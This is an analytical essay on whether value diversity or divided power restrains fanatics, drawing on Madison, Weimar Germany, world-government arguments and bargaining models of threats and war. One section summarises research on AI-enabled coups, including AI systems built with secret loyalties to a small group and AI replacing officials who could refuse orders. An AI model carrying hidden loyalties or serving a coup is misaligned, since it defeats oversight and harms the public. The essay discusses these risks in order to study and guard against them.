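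Dahl's critics have a fair case that constitutions matter more than he allowed. He later wrote that differences in rights between democracies do not come from their constitutional systems. A lawyer writing for FindLaw replied that a British reporter would notice the lack of a First Amendment, and that France had held one of his clients for a year without charge. These are anecdotes, but they show how a rule can matter to an individual even where societies have similar values.

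Latin America also gives Dahl only mixed support. Maxwell Cameron, in *Citizenship deficits in Latin America's democracies*, finds that elected leaders who acted unconstitutionally had recently been a greater threat to the region's democracies than attempted coups or systematic electoral fraud. Some leaders violated the separation of powers while elections continued, which supports Dahl's view that a constitution cannot enforce itself. But ambitious presidents would have had no reason to get around the separation of powers if it made no difference.

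A government and its people's values also influence each other. Dahl wrote that schools, churches and newspapers train people in democratic norms, and he compared this training and agreement on the norms to the hen and the egg. A constitution that protects newspapers and keeps schools out of one party's hands therefore helps to produce the agreement it depends on. Korea suggests how much the government can matter. In 1945 the North and the South had much the same society, but South Koreans are now more than twenty times richer than North Koreans and far freer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats this contrast as almost a natural experiment on the effects of fanatical rule. Foreign armies and alliances also shaped the two countries, so the comparison does not isolate those effects, but nobody could have predicted the difference from the two societies as they were in 1945.

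### The same fanatics in two parliaments

In a parliament where fanatics and four other groups each have 20 per cent of the seats (V is 0.8), the fanatics need two partners to pass a law. Each possible partner knows that the fanatics regard it as an enemy too, and the other four groups can govern without them.

In a second parliament the fanatics again have 20 per cent, but a nationalist party with 31 per cent governs with them because it thinks it can use them. The other 49 per cent is split equally between two wings of an opposition that detest each other. If we count the wings as separate creeds, V is 0.74, only slightly lower than before, yet the fanatics' share of the ruling values is 20/51, or about 39 per cent. If changing the constitution takes two-thirds of the votes, this alliance needs to win over only one wing of the opposition, whereas the fanatics in the five-group parliament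 need three of the other four groups.

Both countries have the same number of fanatics and about the same diversity of values. That diversity restrains the fanatics only where the other groups refuse to help them and the refusal makes a difference.

A group's refusal makes a difference only if the group has a share in decisions. Enslaved people were about 18 per cent of the American population in 1790, but they had no vote, and the variety of interests Madison described did not protect them. A century later, black people were a majority in Mississippi, but the state's 1890 constitution used poll taxes and literacy tests to keep nearly all of them from voting, so a diverse population lived under rulers who held one view of race.

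The groups must also prefer one another to the fanatics. This is hard to ensure, because a fanatic can win an ally who rejects his creed by persuading them that some third group is worse. The rules must also survive long enough for groups that allied with the fanatics to change their minds. A party can usually leave an alliance it regrets, unless its partner has abolished elections.

### Weimar Germany

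Weimar Germany had plenty of diversity. If we treat each party's voters as a creed, V was about 0.85 at the May 1928 parliamentary election and still about 0.77 in July 1932. Over the same period, the combined share of the vote for the Nazis and the Communists, who both wanted to abolish the republic, grew from 13 to 52 per cent.

| Election | Nazis (%) | Communists (%) | Together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
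| May 1928 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| September 1930 | 18.3 | 13.1 | 31.4 |
| July 1932 | 37.3 | 14.3 | 51.6 |
| November 1932 | 33.1 | 16.9 | 50.0 |
| March 1933 | 43.9 | 12.3 | 56.2 |

When Germans voted in March 1933 (the last row), Hitler was already chancellor, an emergency decree had suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire, and the police were arresting Communists. The November 1932 figure, about half, is the better measure of what Germans chose freely. Even then, many of these voters were probably angry about unemployment and did not share the whole creed.

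The Depression pushed farmers, shopkeepers and many of the unemployed towards extreme parties at the same time, as the calculation about independent groups would lead us to fear. The Nazis and Communists hated each other and fought in the streets, but after July 1932 they together held more than half the seats, so no government could have a majority in parliament without one of them. Chancellors governed by presidential decree instead, as they had increasingly done since 1930. The Communists called the Social Democrats "social fascists" and treated them as a main enemy, which left the opposition to Hitler badly split.

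The Nazis still needed an ally, and they found one among conservatives. In January 1933 the former chancellor Franz von Papen helped persuade President Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor, in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. Papen expected to control him. In March the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed a two-thirds majority, and the Catholic Centre Party supplied crucial votes. The Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding, and only the Social Democrats voted against it. By mid-July the Nazi Party was the only legal party.

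Madison expected that a minority faction would be unable to "execute and mask its violence under the forms of the Constitution". The Nazis did so without ever winning a majority in a national election with rival parties. Madison also expected ambition to counteract ambition, but the Nazi deputies willingly voted to make themselves irrelevant. One could reply that Madison would have disapproved of the emergency powers in the Weimar constitution, and that German society lacked Dahl's agreement on the rules. Both are probably true, but they also mean that a German in 1928 could have learned very little about how safe he was by counting creeds.

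### The paradox of tolerance

The philosopher Karl Popper, who left Vienna in 1937, argued in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that "unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance", because the intolerant will destroy tolerant people who do not defend themselves. He still thought it most unwise to suppress intolerant ideas as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check, though people often quote him as if he had approved of silencing extremists. He wanted to keep the right to use force against people who forbid their followers to listen to argument and teach them to answer it with "fists or pistols".

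It is hard to know when to ban a party. In 1928 the Nazis had under 3 per cent of the vote, and a ban would have looked like an overreaction. By 1932 they had over a third, and a ban might have started a civil war. The power to ban parties is also dangerous because a fanatic who comes to office inherits it. Hitler's government used emergency powers to destroy the Communists before it suppressed its other opponents.

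West Germany tried to solve this by giving the decision to its constitutional court. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it declined to ban another far-right party, the NPD, which it found hostile to the constitution but too weak to have a realistic chance of success. That is close to Popper's position. But this approach works only if judges are still independent when the threat becomes serious, so the solution to a problem about diversity depends on a separation of powers.

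### A liberal world government

A liberal government of the whole world would have more diversity than any country. The Pew Research Center estimates that Christians made up about 29 per cent of humanity in 2020, Muslims 26 per cent, people without a religion 24 per cent and Hindus 15 per cent. No creed has a majority, and V is about 0.77. It would be higher if we counted Sunnis and Shias, or Catholics and Protestants, separately. If size and variety protect minorities, a world republic ought to be the safest possible state.

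Madison added that a larger society is better able to govern itself only "provided it lie within a practicable sphere", though he thought a federal system could make this sphere very large. Kant had a similar worry about size. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he argued that laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, and he feared that a world state would therefore end in despotism or civil war. He preferred separate states, despite their wars, and hoped they would form a peaceful federation. He also thought that differences of language and religion kept peoples from merging under one ruler, so he saw diversity more as an obstacle to world government than as a way to make it safe.

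Kant was describing an empire created when one power overwhelmed the others, and his argument applies less clearly to a federation with elections. Modern communications have also weakened his point about distance, but they have weakened part of Madison's argument too. A national majority in 1787 would have needed weeks to learn how strong it was, while a worldwide movement can now do so within hours. Distance always had a drawback, because it keeps citizens from organising against their government as well as against one another.

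If a world government turned tyrannical, nobody outside could intervene, and refugees would have nowhere to go. But without outside enemies, it would lose one common excuse for tyranny. Madison told the Constitutional Convention in 1787 that the means of defence against foreign danger had always been the instruments of tyranny at home. A world government would need no army against foreigners, and its police might be easier to keep small and divided among several commanders.

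A single government would stay liberal mostly for the same reasons a country does. Officials need the cooperation of many people who could refuse it. For example, in March 1920 soldiers seized Berlin for the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp, and the Weimar government fled. Workers called a general strike, senior civil servants would not take Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused him money. His coup collapsed within days.

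### When rulers no longer need people

Advanced AI could remove this safeguard, because a ruler with enough capable AI systems would not need willing soldiers, clerks or bankers. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that the United States would by default stop being a liberal democracy if it won a race to superintelligent AI, because a company's chief executive or board would control the AI systems. The real government would then be an oligarchy or a dictatorship, regardless of the constitution. The commenter did not think this inevitable, since the government might assert some control before the systems could help the company prevent it. That would not settle who in the government gave the orders.

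*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, April 2025) describes three ways in which a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the government and army later rely on. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. None of these routes requires many supporters, so the number of creeds in the population would make little difference.

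Their remedies resemble Madison's separated powers more than his multiplicity of sects. They propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, that outside experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have exclusive use of the most powerful capabilities. The armed forces could also buy AI systems from several developers, so that one corrupted system would not be enough for a coup. All of this could happen under a single government, without giving anyone an independent army.

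Diversity might still help such rules pass. As long as no group knows who will control the strongest AI, each has a selfish reason to prevent anyone from using it to rule the others. A group that expects to control the strongest AI has much less reason to agree, so the rules become harder to pass as one group pulls ahead.

Training AI systems to obey the law would also work better against some fanatics than others. An AI civil service would presumably have refused Kapp, who had no legal authority. The Enabling Act is a harder case, because it had a two-thirds majority and the president's signature. To refuse Hitler's orders after that, the system would have had to reject the vote because the police had locked up some of the deputies.

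## What restrains a fanatic when power is divided

If a fanatic takes over one state in a world of many, the other states' armies may keep him from taking more territory. But the people he already rules need someone to come in and stop him, and the other states may defend their own borders without being willing to invade his.

### Guarding a border and crossing it

States often restrain a fanatic out of self-interest. A government that cares nothing about his victims will still fight for its own land, and may help a neighbour to avoid being next. This can save many people. Of the roughly six million Jews whom the Nazis murdered, fewer than 200,000 were German. Most of the others lived in countries that Germany had invaded, and would probably have survived if Germany's neighbours had held it within its 1937 borders.

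Stopping cruelty inside a fanatic's own territory is harder, because outsiders must be able to intervene and care enough to accept the losses. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days until Serbian forces left Kosovo. Its members had several motives, including concern for Kosovo's Albanians. But in 1994, while extremists in Rwanda were murdering more than half a million people, the UN Security Council voted to cut its force there from about 2,500 to 270. Several governments could have sent troops to stop much of the killing but chose not to.

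Dividing power leaves other states able to intervene against a fanatic, but whether they care enough to do so depends on their values. If 99 states admire what the hundredth is doing, or don't mind it, its prisoners are no better off than they would be under a world government.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* looks at how the most fanatical regimes of the past ended. Nonviolent protest has brought down many governments, as the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found in 2011, but not the most totalitarian ones. (The communist governments of eastern Europe fell in 1989 partly because Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to liberalise the Soviet Union.) Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies overthrew the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. North Korea's regime has lasted since 1948. The essay also lists Iran's regime as surviving, but it came out about two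 weeks before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026.

The two invasions are weak evidence that rivals will rescue a fanatic's victims, because both regimes had attacked their neighbours. Britain and France declared war on Germany when it invaded Poland, after six years in which they had not intervened to stop it persecuting its own Jews. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 after repeated Khmer Rouge raids across the border. By then the regime had caused well over a million deaths. Stalin and Mao were sometimes aggressive abroad, but they never provoked an alliance strong enough to overthrow them, and no foreign army came to help the millions who died in their camps and famines. The only large invasion of Stalin's Soviet Union was Hitler's. A fanatic studying this history might conclude that he could do almost anything at home if he left strong countries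 alone.

Separate states give people somewhere to flee, which a world government would not. More than half of Germany's Jews emigrated before the war. But refugees need one state to let them leave and another to admit them. Wartime Germany stopped Jews from leaving, as North Korea does with its citizens today. When 32 countries met at Évian in July 1938 to discuss Jewish refugees, nearly all declined to take many more.

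### Why rivals stand aside

Other powers may be unable to stop a fanatic if defence is too strong. North Korea's economy produces only about $30 billion a year, but it can threaten enormous damage to anyone who attacks it. Althaus and colleagues think that future technology or the settlement of space could strengthen defence further, so that a small power could hold out against a much larger one. This would help contain a fanatic by making it hard for him to conquer his neighbours, but it would also keep him safe at home because they could not conquer him.

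Outsiders may also believe they have no right to interfere. Many people see intervention as a form of colonialism, or want their country to stay out of foreign quarrels. In countries that value tolerance, people may hesitate to condemn cruelty that has a religious or cultural justification, for fear of seeming bigoted. The essay grants that respect for sovereignty usually does good, because without it fanatics would have more excuses for war. Hitler, for example, claimed to be protecting an oppressed German minority when he demanded part of Czechoslovakia in 1938.

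People often care too little to intervene. Most of us would give up something to stop a neighbour from torturing his child, but much less to stop a government on the other side of the world from torturing children. Future victims may seem even more remote. If a regime torments digital minds, outsiders may doubt that such minds can suffer at all, which gives them an excuse not to spend money on stopping it.

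Rivalry among the great powers can protect a fanatic as well as restrain him, because a government may help a fanatic who shares its enemy. Stalin was an indispensable ally against Hitler. In the 1980s the United States armed Islamist fighters in Afghanistan against the Soviet Union, and some of them later joined the Taliban and al-Qaeda. After Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power, China and the United States voted to let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations, because both wanted to weaken Vietnam and its Soviet ally.

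Each rival may also wait for the others to pay. Suppose that ten equally rich states each value a dollar spent on their own projects at 1 and a dollar spent on stopping a distant cruelty at 0.2. Without an agreement, each state will spend its money on its own projects. But if all ten promise to match one another's contributions, then for every dollar a state gives, ten dollars go toward stopping the cruelty. The state values those ten dollars at 10 × 0.2 = 2, twice as much as a dollar spent on its own projects, so the agreement is worth making.

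A single ruler with all the money and the same preferences would have nobody to match his contributions, so he would spend everything on his own projects. Divided power can therefore make people who care a little do more than one such person would do alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* similarly reports that, for most of the kinds of preference it examined, spending on shared goals rose when power was spread out and people could coordinate. (Forethought is a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.) The paper also says that people's long-run preferences are very uncertain, and that a goal everyone shares could be a bad one, such as sadism.

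In the example, the agreement works only if each state values a dollar spent on the rescue at more than 0.1. If they value it at 0.05, ten matched dollars are worth only 0.5 to each state, so each would rather keep its own dollar. Dividing power can multiply the effect of a small amount of concern, but it has no effect if the states have no concern at all.

### Regimes that might never end

Until now, victims of a regime that nobody would overthrow could hope to outlive the ruler. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released most of the prisoners in his camps, and after Mao died in 1976, China's leaders gave up many of his policies. Advanced AI might take away this hope. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, AI could make surveillance, censorship and propaganda so effective that a regime could easily crush any opposition. Medicine might keep the ruler alive indefinitely,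 or he might have his brain copied into a computer and continue to rule.

Competition might still gradually weaken such a regime, because rejecting evidence puts it at a disadvantage. The Nazis dismissed relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", which contributed to the failure of their nuclear programme, and many of the scientists they drove out went to work for their enemies. A regime that makes its AI systems reproduce its false beliefs could likewise fall behind rivals whose systems are trained to find the truth. But fanatics can let their engineers think freely while enforcing the creed on everyone else, or they can steal what others invent. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons with the help of stolen designs. And where defence is very strong, a regime can survive even after falling far behind, as North Korea's has.

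The essay therefore treats as a real possibility a future in which fanatics neither die out nor conquer everyone, but permanently keep a small part of the universe. Fanatical regimes rule only about 2 per cent of the world's people today, which is reassuring, but a fanatic with 1 per cent of the reachable universe could still cause suffering on an astronomical scale. In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the philosopher William MacAskill put the number of galaxies within reach at about 8 billion, so 1 per cent would be about 80 million. A regime of that size could pass the threshold for an s-risk, about a thousand times today's suffering, in a tiny part of its territory.

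Containment would still have done a great deal of good, since 1 per cent is only a hundredth of the whole. But it may protect fewer people than it did in the past. Hitler had to invade Poland before he could murder most of his victims, while a future ruler might create his victims at home as digital minds. He also might not stop when he ran out of enemies, because his regime could always find others to punish. The essay describes "purity spirals", in which followers compete to prove their devotion and condemn anyone less extreme, as they did during the Terror in revolutionary France and Mao's Cultural Revolution.

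Althaus and his co-authors reject the conclusion that other powers should destroy every fanatical regime at any cost, because such absolutism could itself start wars.

Their scenario depends on power staying divided. They point out that no single state has ever ruled the world, and that even after the Cold War, when the United States was far stronger than any other country, North Korea and Iran kept their independence. Several American companies and China are developing advanced AI, and if progress is fairly gradual, perhaps none of them will get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Nuclear weapons might also protect weaker states for some time.

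Forecasters have come to think a multipolar world more likely. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) asks users of the forecasting website whether extremely powerful AI will lead to a single dominant power or a multipolar world. In October 2024, 54 forecasters gave a multipolar world a 50 per cent chance, with a published range of 26 to 83 per cent. By November 2025 the figure was 67 per cent, from 59 forecasters, and Althaus and colleagues recorded 74 per cent on 16 January 2026. These are the guesses of a few dozen people about something that has never happened. They also concern only how many powers there will be, and a multipolar world could have many fanatical rulers or none.

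### A hundred actors, five of them fanatical

We can isolate the effect of dividing power by holding everyone's values fixed. Suppose the world has 100 equally powerful actors, five of whom are fanatics who want to torment people they regard as evil. The other 95 dislike this but will not go to war over it.

If each of the 100 actors rules its own territory, the fanatics can do as they like in 5 per cent of the world. If all 100 instead decide everything by majority vote and obey the result, the fanatics always lose and can torment nobody. This change helps the victims even though it raises C, the concentration of power, from 0.01 to 1. But if the fanatics win over enough of the others to reach 51 votes, they would control the whole world under majority rule, compared with 51 per cent of it under divided territory.

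In an intermediate arrangement, each actor runs its own territory, but they decide jointly whether to ban cruelty. If changing the law takes two thirds of the votes, or 67 out of 100, fanatics need only 34 votes to block a ban when cruelty starts out legal, but 67 to repeal a ban that is already in place. The table shows how much of the world the fanatics could fill with cruelty under each arrangement.

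| Fanatics among 100 actors | Separate territories, no common rule | Majority decides everything | Separate territories, two thirds needed to pass a ban | Separate territories, two thirds needed to repeal a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 34 | 34% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| 51 | 51% | 100% | 51% | 0% |
| 67 | 67% | 100% | 67% | 67% |

The United States had the wrong starting rule on slavery. In 1860, 15 of its 33 states allowed slavery, and a constitutional amendment needed the consent of three quarters of the states, or 25. The 18 free states could not have abolished slavery that way even if they had all agreed. The Thirteenth Amendment passed only in 1865, as the Civil War was ending, and since then anyone who wanted to bring slavery back has needed the consent of three quarters of the states.

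The last column of the table, which looks best, assumes that everybody obeys the ban. Fanatics who controlled 51 per cent of the world's forces would probably ignore it, however hard it was to repeal. Even fanatics with five per cent might ignore it if they could defend their territory, and the others would then have to decide whether to invade. Without enforcement, the outcomes would be those in the first column.

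Between separate territories and majority rule, the better choice depends on how likely the fanatics are to grow. Suppose that there is a 10 per cent chance that they will grow from five actors to 55, and that otherwise they will stay at five. With separate territories they would rule on average

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%

of the world. Under majority rule they would have a 10 per cent chance of ruling everything, which also averages 10 per cent. If they are less likely to grow than that, majority rule is safer on average, and if they are more likely to grow, separate territories are. The averages do not settle whether a gamble on the whole world is worse than a certain mixture, and *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) notes that a permanent dictator's world could be anything from as bad as possible to as good as possible, while dividing resources among groups makes results in between more likely.

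Majority rule has another weakness even while the fanatics are few. If the other 95 actors split 48 to 47 over taxes, either side can win with the fanatics' five votes, and the fanatics might ask for a prison camp in return. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns of concessions like this, although it argues that joint decisions would probably prevent the very worst outcomes as long as fanatics remain a minority. Requiring a two-thirds majority for everything would make the five votes much less valuable, since adding them to either side would not be enough to win. But it would also let any 34 actors veto things that would be very good for everyone else.

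Majorities can do harm even when there are no fanatics. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a majority might ban the best things in life along with the worst. It gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit, though someone who cares only about pleasure might consider them the best goods money can buy. Separate territories would let harmless eccentrics live as they choose even if the majority disagreed, but would also leave a fanatic free to mistreat his prisoners.

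### A thousand galaxies each

In *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, a Future of Life Institute podcast from September 2018, MacAskill suggested dividing territory much more finely. He was discussing how humanity might spend a very long time, perhaps a million years, working out what is valuable before making irreversible choices. One possibility, he said, was to divide the universe equally among the roughly ten billion people alive, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and let them trade. He thought this "would get a pretty good outcome", but he had doubts about whether anyone could enforce the division far into the future. He also had doubts about whether it was the best procedure, because many people might miss the correct moral view, if there is one.

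Divided power is attractive because it allows trade. Someone who wants only a comfortable life has little use for a thousand galaxies and might sell 999 of them to people with larger plans. People who care about suffering wherever it occurs could buy resources or pay others to treat their creatures well. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes this kind of bargaining, combined with partial agreement about what is good, as the most likely route to a very good future.

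Fanatics are hard to bargain with, however. Althaus and colleagues point out that many of them regard compromise as betrayal, and that some have goals no bargain could reconcile with those of others. No arrangement could satisfy both a Nazi who wants a world without Jews and Jews who want to live. A sadist might agree to free his victims in exchange for payment, but paying him would give others a reason to threaten cruelty too.

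By 2025 MacAskill had become much less optimistic. He told 80,000 Hours that equal shares seem fair and that they originally attracted him because they would allow so many attempts at a good society. If billions of people each built the society they wanted, at least one would almost certainly be wonderful, but at least one would almost certainly be terrible. He thought a single sadist among 8 billion people would probably be enough to make the whole outcome bad.

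That conclusion depends on how we add up good and bad. MacAskill was considering the view that there is a limit to how good the universe can be but no limit to how bad. On that view, after the first wonderful galaxies, further ones add very little, while every galaxy of torment counts in full. If goodness has no limit either, billions of happy galaxies could outweigh the sadist's one. Even then, MacAskill would not expect equal shares to do well, because only the people who happened to want the best thing would produce it, and the rest of the universe would go to something else.

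There would also probably be far more than one cruel owner. If 8 billion people each owned a galaxy and one in a million would use it to torment others, such people would own 8,000 galaxies. The actual proportion may be much higher. Althaus and his co-authors asked people in six countries whether we should create hell, if it does not exist, to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. They kept the answers of 1,084 respondents. Depending on the country, 11 to 25 per cent of them agreed, chose "forever" again when asked separately how long such punishment should last, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. The samples were not representative, and people who click through an online survey may not mean what they say. But for someone with a galaxy and an obedient AI, inflicting such punishment might take little more effort than answering the survey.

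Equal shares would also give fanatics more power than they have now. Their share of the universe would match their share of the population, very roughly 6 to 12 per cent. Today most of them live under governments that stop them from hurting people, and the division would remove those governments.

Everyone who received a share would be fairly safe, at least if galaxies are easy to defend. Those who received nothing would be at risk, such as children born later and digital minds that an owner created to suffer. MacAskill himself asks why the people who happen to be alive at the time should get everything.

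*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites his original suggestion as an example of broad sovereignty, which risks giving fanatics unchecked power within their own domains. It describes pooled decisions as safer but still vulnerable, and proposes that any founding charter for the future include a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme suffering. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, sketched a similar mixture. Delegates would need a very large majority to take any irrevocable step. If they could not agree, they would divide things up while trying to prevent anyone from doing things that other groups particularly hated.

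The order of these steps matters because, if distant star systems are easy to defend, the ban and some means of enforcing it must be in place before their owners leave. Afterwards, the only remedy would be an invasion that would probably fail. Before the division, everyone still needs everyone else's consent to get a share, but that is also when whoever has the most powerful AI can bargain hardest over the charter's terms.

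## What a threat needs: opposed aims, independent power and commitment

A person who owned a galaxy might fill it with suffering because a compassionate neighbour would give up a great deal to stop him, even if he didn't enjoy the suffering or think anybody deserved it. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an AI system could similarly cause an s-risk without "wanting" to, if creating suffering helped it reach some other goal.

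### The collector and his neighbour

Suppose a collector wants to own as many galaxies as possible and does not care who suffers. His neighbour cares about suffering wherever it occurs. He demands ten of her galaxies and says that if she refuses, he will create trillions of minds and torture them. Carrying out the threat would use one galaxy's worth of his resources, but she would find it as bad as losing 50 galaxies.

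| What happens | Collector | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | +10 | −10 |
| She refuses and he does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| She refuses and he carries out the threat | −1 | −50 |

Once she has refused, the collector would do better to drop the threat, because torture would use up a galaxy and gain him nothing. If she knows this, she will refuse. He therefore needs to bind himself in advance, perhaps by building machines that will carry out the threat automatically. If she learns about the machines in time, her best option is to give in. But she may think he is bluffing, or she may already have sworn never to give in to blackmail. If she refuses for either reason, the machines start and trillions of minds suffer, although neither of them wanted it.

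A threat like this can be worth making even if it will probably fail. If *q* is the chance that she refuses, a collector who has bound himself gains on average

10 × (1 − q) − 1 × q

galaxies, which is more than zero as long as *q* is below 10/11, or about 91 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance of refusal he still expects a small profit, and the torture happens nine times out of ten. If carrying out the threat cost him 20 galaxies, for example because she would retaliate, he would make it only if the chance of refusal was below a third. The most dangerous threats are therefore the ones that cost little to carry out, and torturing digital minds might cost very little.

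In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) classes carrying out threats, like war, as a failure of cooperation that wastes resources. The threatener uses resources to cause the harm and may face retaliation or legal action. Clifton expects that such losses could grow enormously as the parties become more capable.

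The neighbour's compassion exposes her to this threat. If she cared only about paperclips, he would threaten to destroy her paperclips, and nobody would need to suffer. Kokotajlo (2019) concludes from this in *The Commitment Races problem* that if we built an AI system that shared our values and it fought agents with other values, we might wish we had built one that only wanted paperclips. Threats would also spoil the kind of bargaining that *Convergence and Compromise* presents as a reason for hope.

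### Which ingredients are values and which are power

The collector's threat has four ingredients.

| Ingredient | In the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Something to demand | He wants galaxies that she wants to keep | Values, though she must also own something |
| A harm that she minds more than he does | The torture costs him 1 and her 50 | Values |
| Independent means | He has the resources, and she cannot stop him | Power |
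| Commitment | His machines will act even if he regrets it | Technology, reputation or character |

The threatener needs enough power to cause the harm, which may be far less than he would need to win a war. If his target owned 99 per cent of the universe and he owned 1 per cent, the concentration of power, C, would be about 0.98, close to that of a singleton. He could still make the threat if she had no way to reach his computers.

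Commitment is the hardest of the three to classify, because it can also come from a person's values. A sadist needs no machine to bind him to a threat, since he would enjoy carrying it out. A retributivist may come to think that anyone who defies him deserves the punishment. Someone with neither motive may still carry out a threat so that the next victim believes him. The political scientist James Fearon mentions that some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam as efforts to keep up a reputation for being willing to fight.

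A threat can also work with a weaker commitment. Suppose a threatener would lose 50 in a war and gain 10 from the concession he wants, so nobody believes he would start a war. He might still take an action with a one in twenty chance of starting one by accident. His expected loss is only 2.5, so the action is worth taking if it wins him the concession. Schwarz and Sonin, in *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments*, find that a potential aggressor's bargaining power increases greatly once it can make such threats.

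The victim must also believe that giving in will help. Cebul and his co-authors cite a review of 15 prominent cases in which the United States tried to coerce other countries. It found no complete successes, and more failures than partial successes, although the United States had the power to do what it threatened. A government that expects the Americans to attack regardless of what it does, or to make further demands, has little reason to give up its weapons. An effective threat therefore includes a promise to leave the victim alone if he complies.

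### Why there is usually a deal

Conflicting aims do not explain why anyone would carry out a threat or fight a war, because both sides could usually do better by agreeing beforehand to the outcome the fight would have produced. Fearon (1995) showed this with a simple model in *Rationalist Explanations for War*.

Two states, A and B, both want the whole of a territory worth 1. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it, and fighting costs each side 0.1. On average, then, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A will accept any share above 0.5. B will accept any share above 0.3, which means letting A have anything up to 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer every split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to a war. If *p* is A's chance of winning and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range of possible deals runs from

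p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>.

The two states in this model have directly opposed aims, since every acre one gains is an acre the other loses. They can still find a deal because both want to avoid the damage of war.

Fearon assumes that the costs of fighting are positive, and notes that this would fail if a state enjoyed fighting for its own sake. Suppose A loves war so much that fighting is worth an extra 0.3 to it, even after subtracting its losses. A will now accept nothing below 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. B will still give up no more than 0.7, so no deal exists that both prefer to war.

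A milder taste for war would not have this effect. If fighting were worth only an extra 0.05 to A, A would settle for 0.65, and B would rather give it that than fight. A deal exists whenever A's enjoyment of war is smaller than B's loss from it. Rulers who like war a little can therefore live in peace with neighbours who dread it, although the neighbours will have to make concessions.

The model also assumes that the states can divide the territory as finely as they like, and that neither prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed share. Fearon doubts that many leaders have preferred such gambles, but he mentions Hitler as a possible exception.

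The collector and his neighbour would also both accept a range of deals, since she would hand over as many as 50 galaxies to prevent the torture and he would settle for far fewer. But a deal between them is good only compared with the torture, and she would have been better off if he had never been able to threaten her.

### Five causes of war

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* draws on work by Fearon and the economist Christopher Blattman to list five reasons why people fail to find a deal. It argues that fanaticism worsens all of them except private information. The table sorts the five by how much each results from what people want and believe, and how much from the lack of an authority over both sides.

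| Cause | Values and beliefs | Lack of a common authority |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Main source, especially overconfidence | Lets the overconfident side start a war |
| Sacred values | Main source | Leaves force as a way to settle the matter |
| Unchecked leaders | The ruler cares little about his people's losses | Nobody above him can stop him |
| Private information | Opposed aims give each side a reason to bluff | Nobody can make either side tell the truth |
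| Commitment problems | Opposed aims give each side a reason to cheat | Main source |

Misperception matters because each side acts on its own estimate of its chances. Suppose that A thinks it has a 0.9 chance of winning, B thinks it has a 0.7 chance, and fighting would cost each side 0.1 of the territory's value. A then insists on 0.8 of the territory and B on 0.6, which adds up to 1.4 times the territory. At these costs, the two sides can reach a deal only if their estimates add up to less than 1.2. People who think that God or the laws of history are on their side are especially likely to be overconfident. In 2014 Islamic State went to war with a budget of perhaps $2 billion against a coalition whose leading member spent hundreds of billions on its armed forces.

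An unchecked leader can start a war whose losses fall mostly on other people. If A's people would lose 0.1 from the war but its dictator only 0.01, he will insist on 0.59, whereas a government that shared its people's losses would settle for 0.5. The range of deals both sides would accept shrinks from 0.2 to 0.11 but does not disappear. It could disappear if he expected the war to bring him glory or keep him in office. War starts this way only when a ruler has bad priorities, too much power at home, and a rival abroad he can fight. Elections may not help if the voters also want the war, and people sometimes fight by choice. Tens of thousands of people from more than eighty countries travelled voluntarily to Syria to join Islamic State.

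Private information needs both opposed aims and separate armies. Suppose that A makes a single demand and does not know how much B fears war. A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is weary and would lose 0.3 by fighting, and a 40 per cent chance that B is determined and would lose only 0.1. If A demands 0.7, B will accept either way. If A demands 0.9, a weary B will accept and a determined B will fight, so A gets on average

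0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

A therefore makes the bigger demand and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war. A determined B would want to warn A, but a weary B would give the same warning, so A learns nothing from it. In July 1914 a German minister dismissed Russia's warnings in advance, writing that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Ten years earlier, the Russians had refused to compromise with Japan because they were almost certain they would win a war. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. The Japanese had good reasons for their estimate but could not explain them without revealing their plans.

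If A and B had the same impartial aims, neither would gain by bluffing. If one court had authority over both, it could demand their records and punish them for lying. Fearon adds that a state can make its warnings believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising its army, but this can make war more likely.

### Sacred values

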